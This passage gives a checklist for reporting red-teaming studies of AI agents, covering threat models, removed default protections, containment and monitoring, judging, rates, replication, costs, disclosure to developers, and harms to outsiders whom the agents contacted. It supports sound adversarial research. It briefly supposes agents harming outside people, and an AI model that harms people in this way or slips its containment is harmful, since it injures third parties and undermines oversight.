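The checklist below includes several recommendations from Kapoor and colleagues, such as stating what the exercise measures and reporting costs. Researchers who claim only that a failure can happen may leave the entries on rates and replication blank, provided they say so.

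| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether it concerns a possibility, a rate, a cause or a comparison, and the estimand for any number |
| Threat model | The attackers' goals, access, knowledge and time |
| Agents | Model and framework versions, tools, memory, and any default protections removed |
| People | How many took part, their experience and pay, and how the team handled consent and ethics review |
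| Design | Who attacked which agent, when agents were reset, the stopping rule, and what the team preregistered |
| Containment | Network limits and how staff tested them, caps, monitoring, and the realism lost |
| Human help | Each intervention, and each request for help that staff declined |
| Judging | The success criterion, what the judge saw, and its error rates |
| Counts | All attempts and sessions, with successes, failures, unresolved cases and halted sessions |
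| Rates | The divisor, the interval, and how it allows for repeated attempts by one person |
| Classification | The unit, the codebook, and agreement between coders |
| Selection | How the team chose the published cases, and how many it left out |
| Replication | Results of fresh runs with and without the suspected cause |
| Cost | Money, model calls and staff time |
| Outsiders | Whom the agents contacted or harmed, when the team told them, and whom they can contact |
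| Disclosure | Which developers received each report and when, and whether the attack still works |
| Data access | What is public, what the team withheld and why, who can apply, and what each group can verify |
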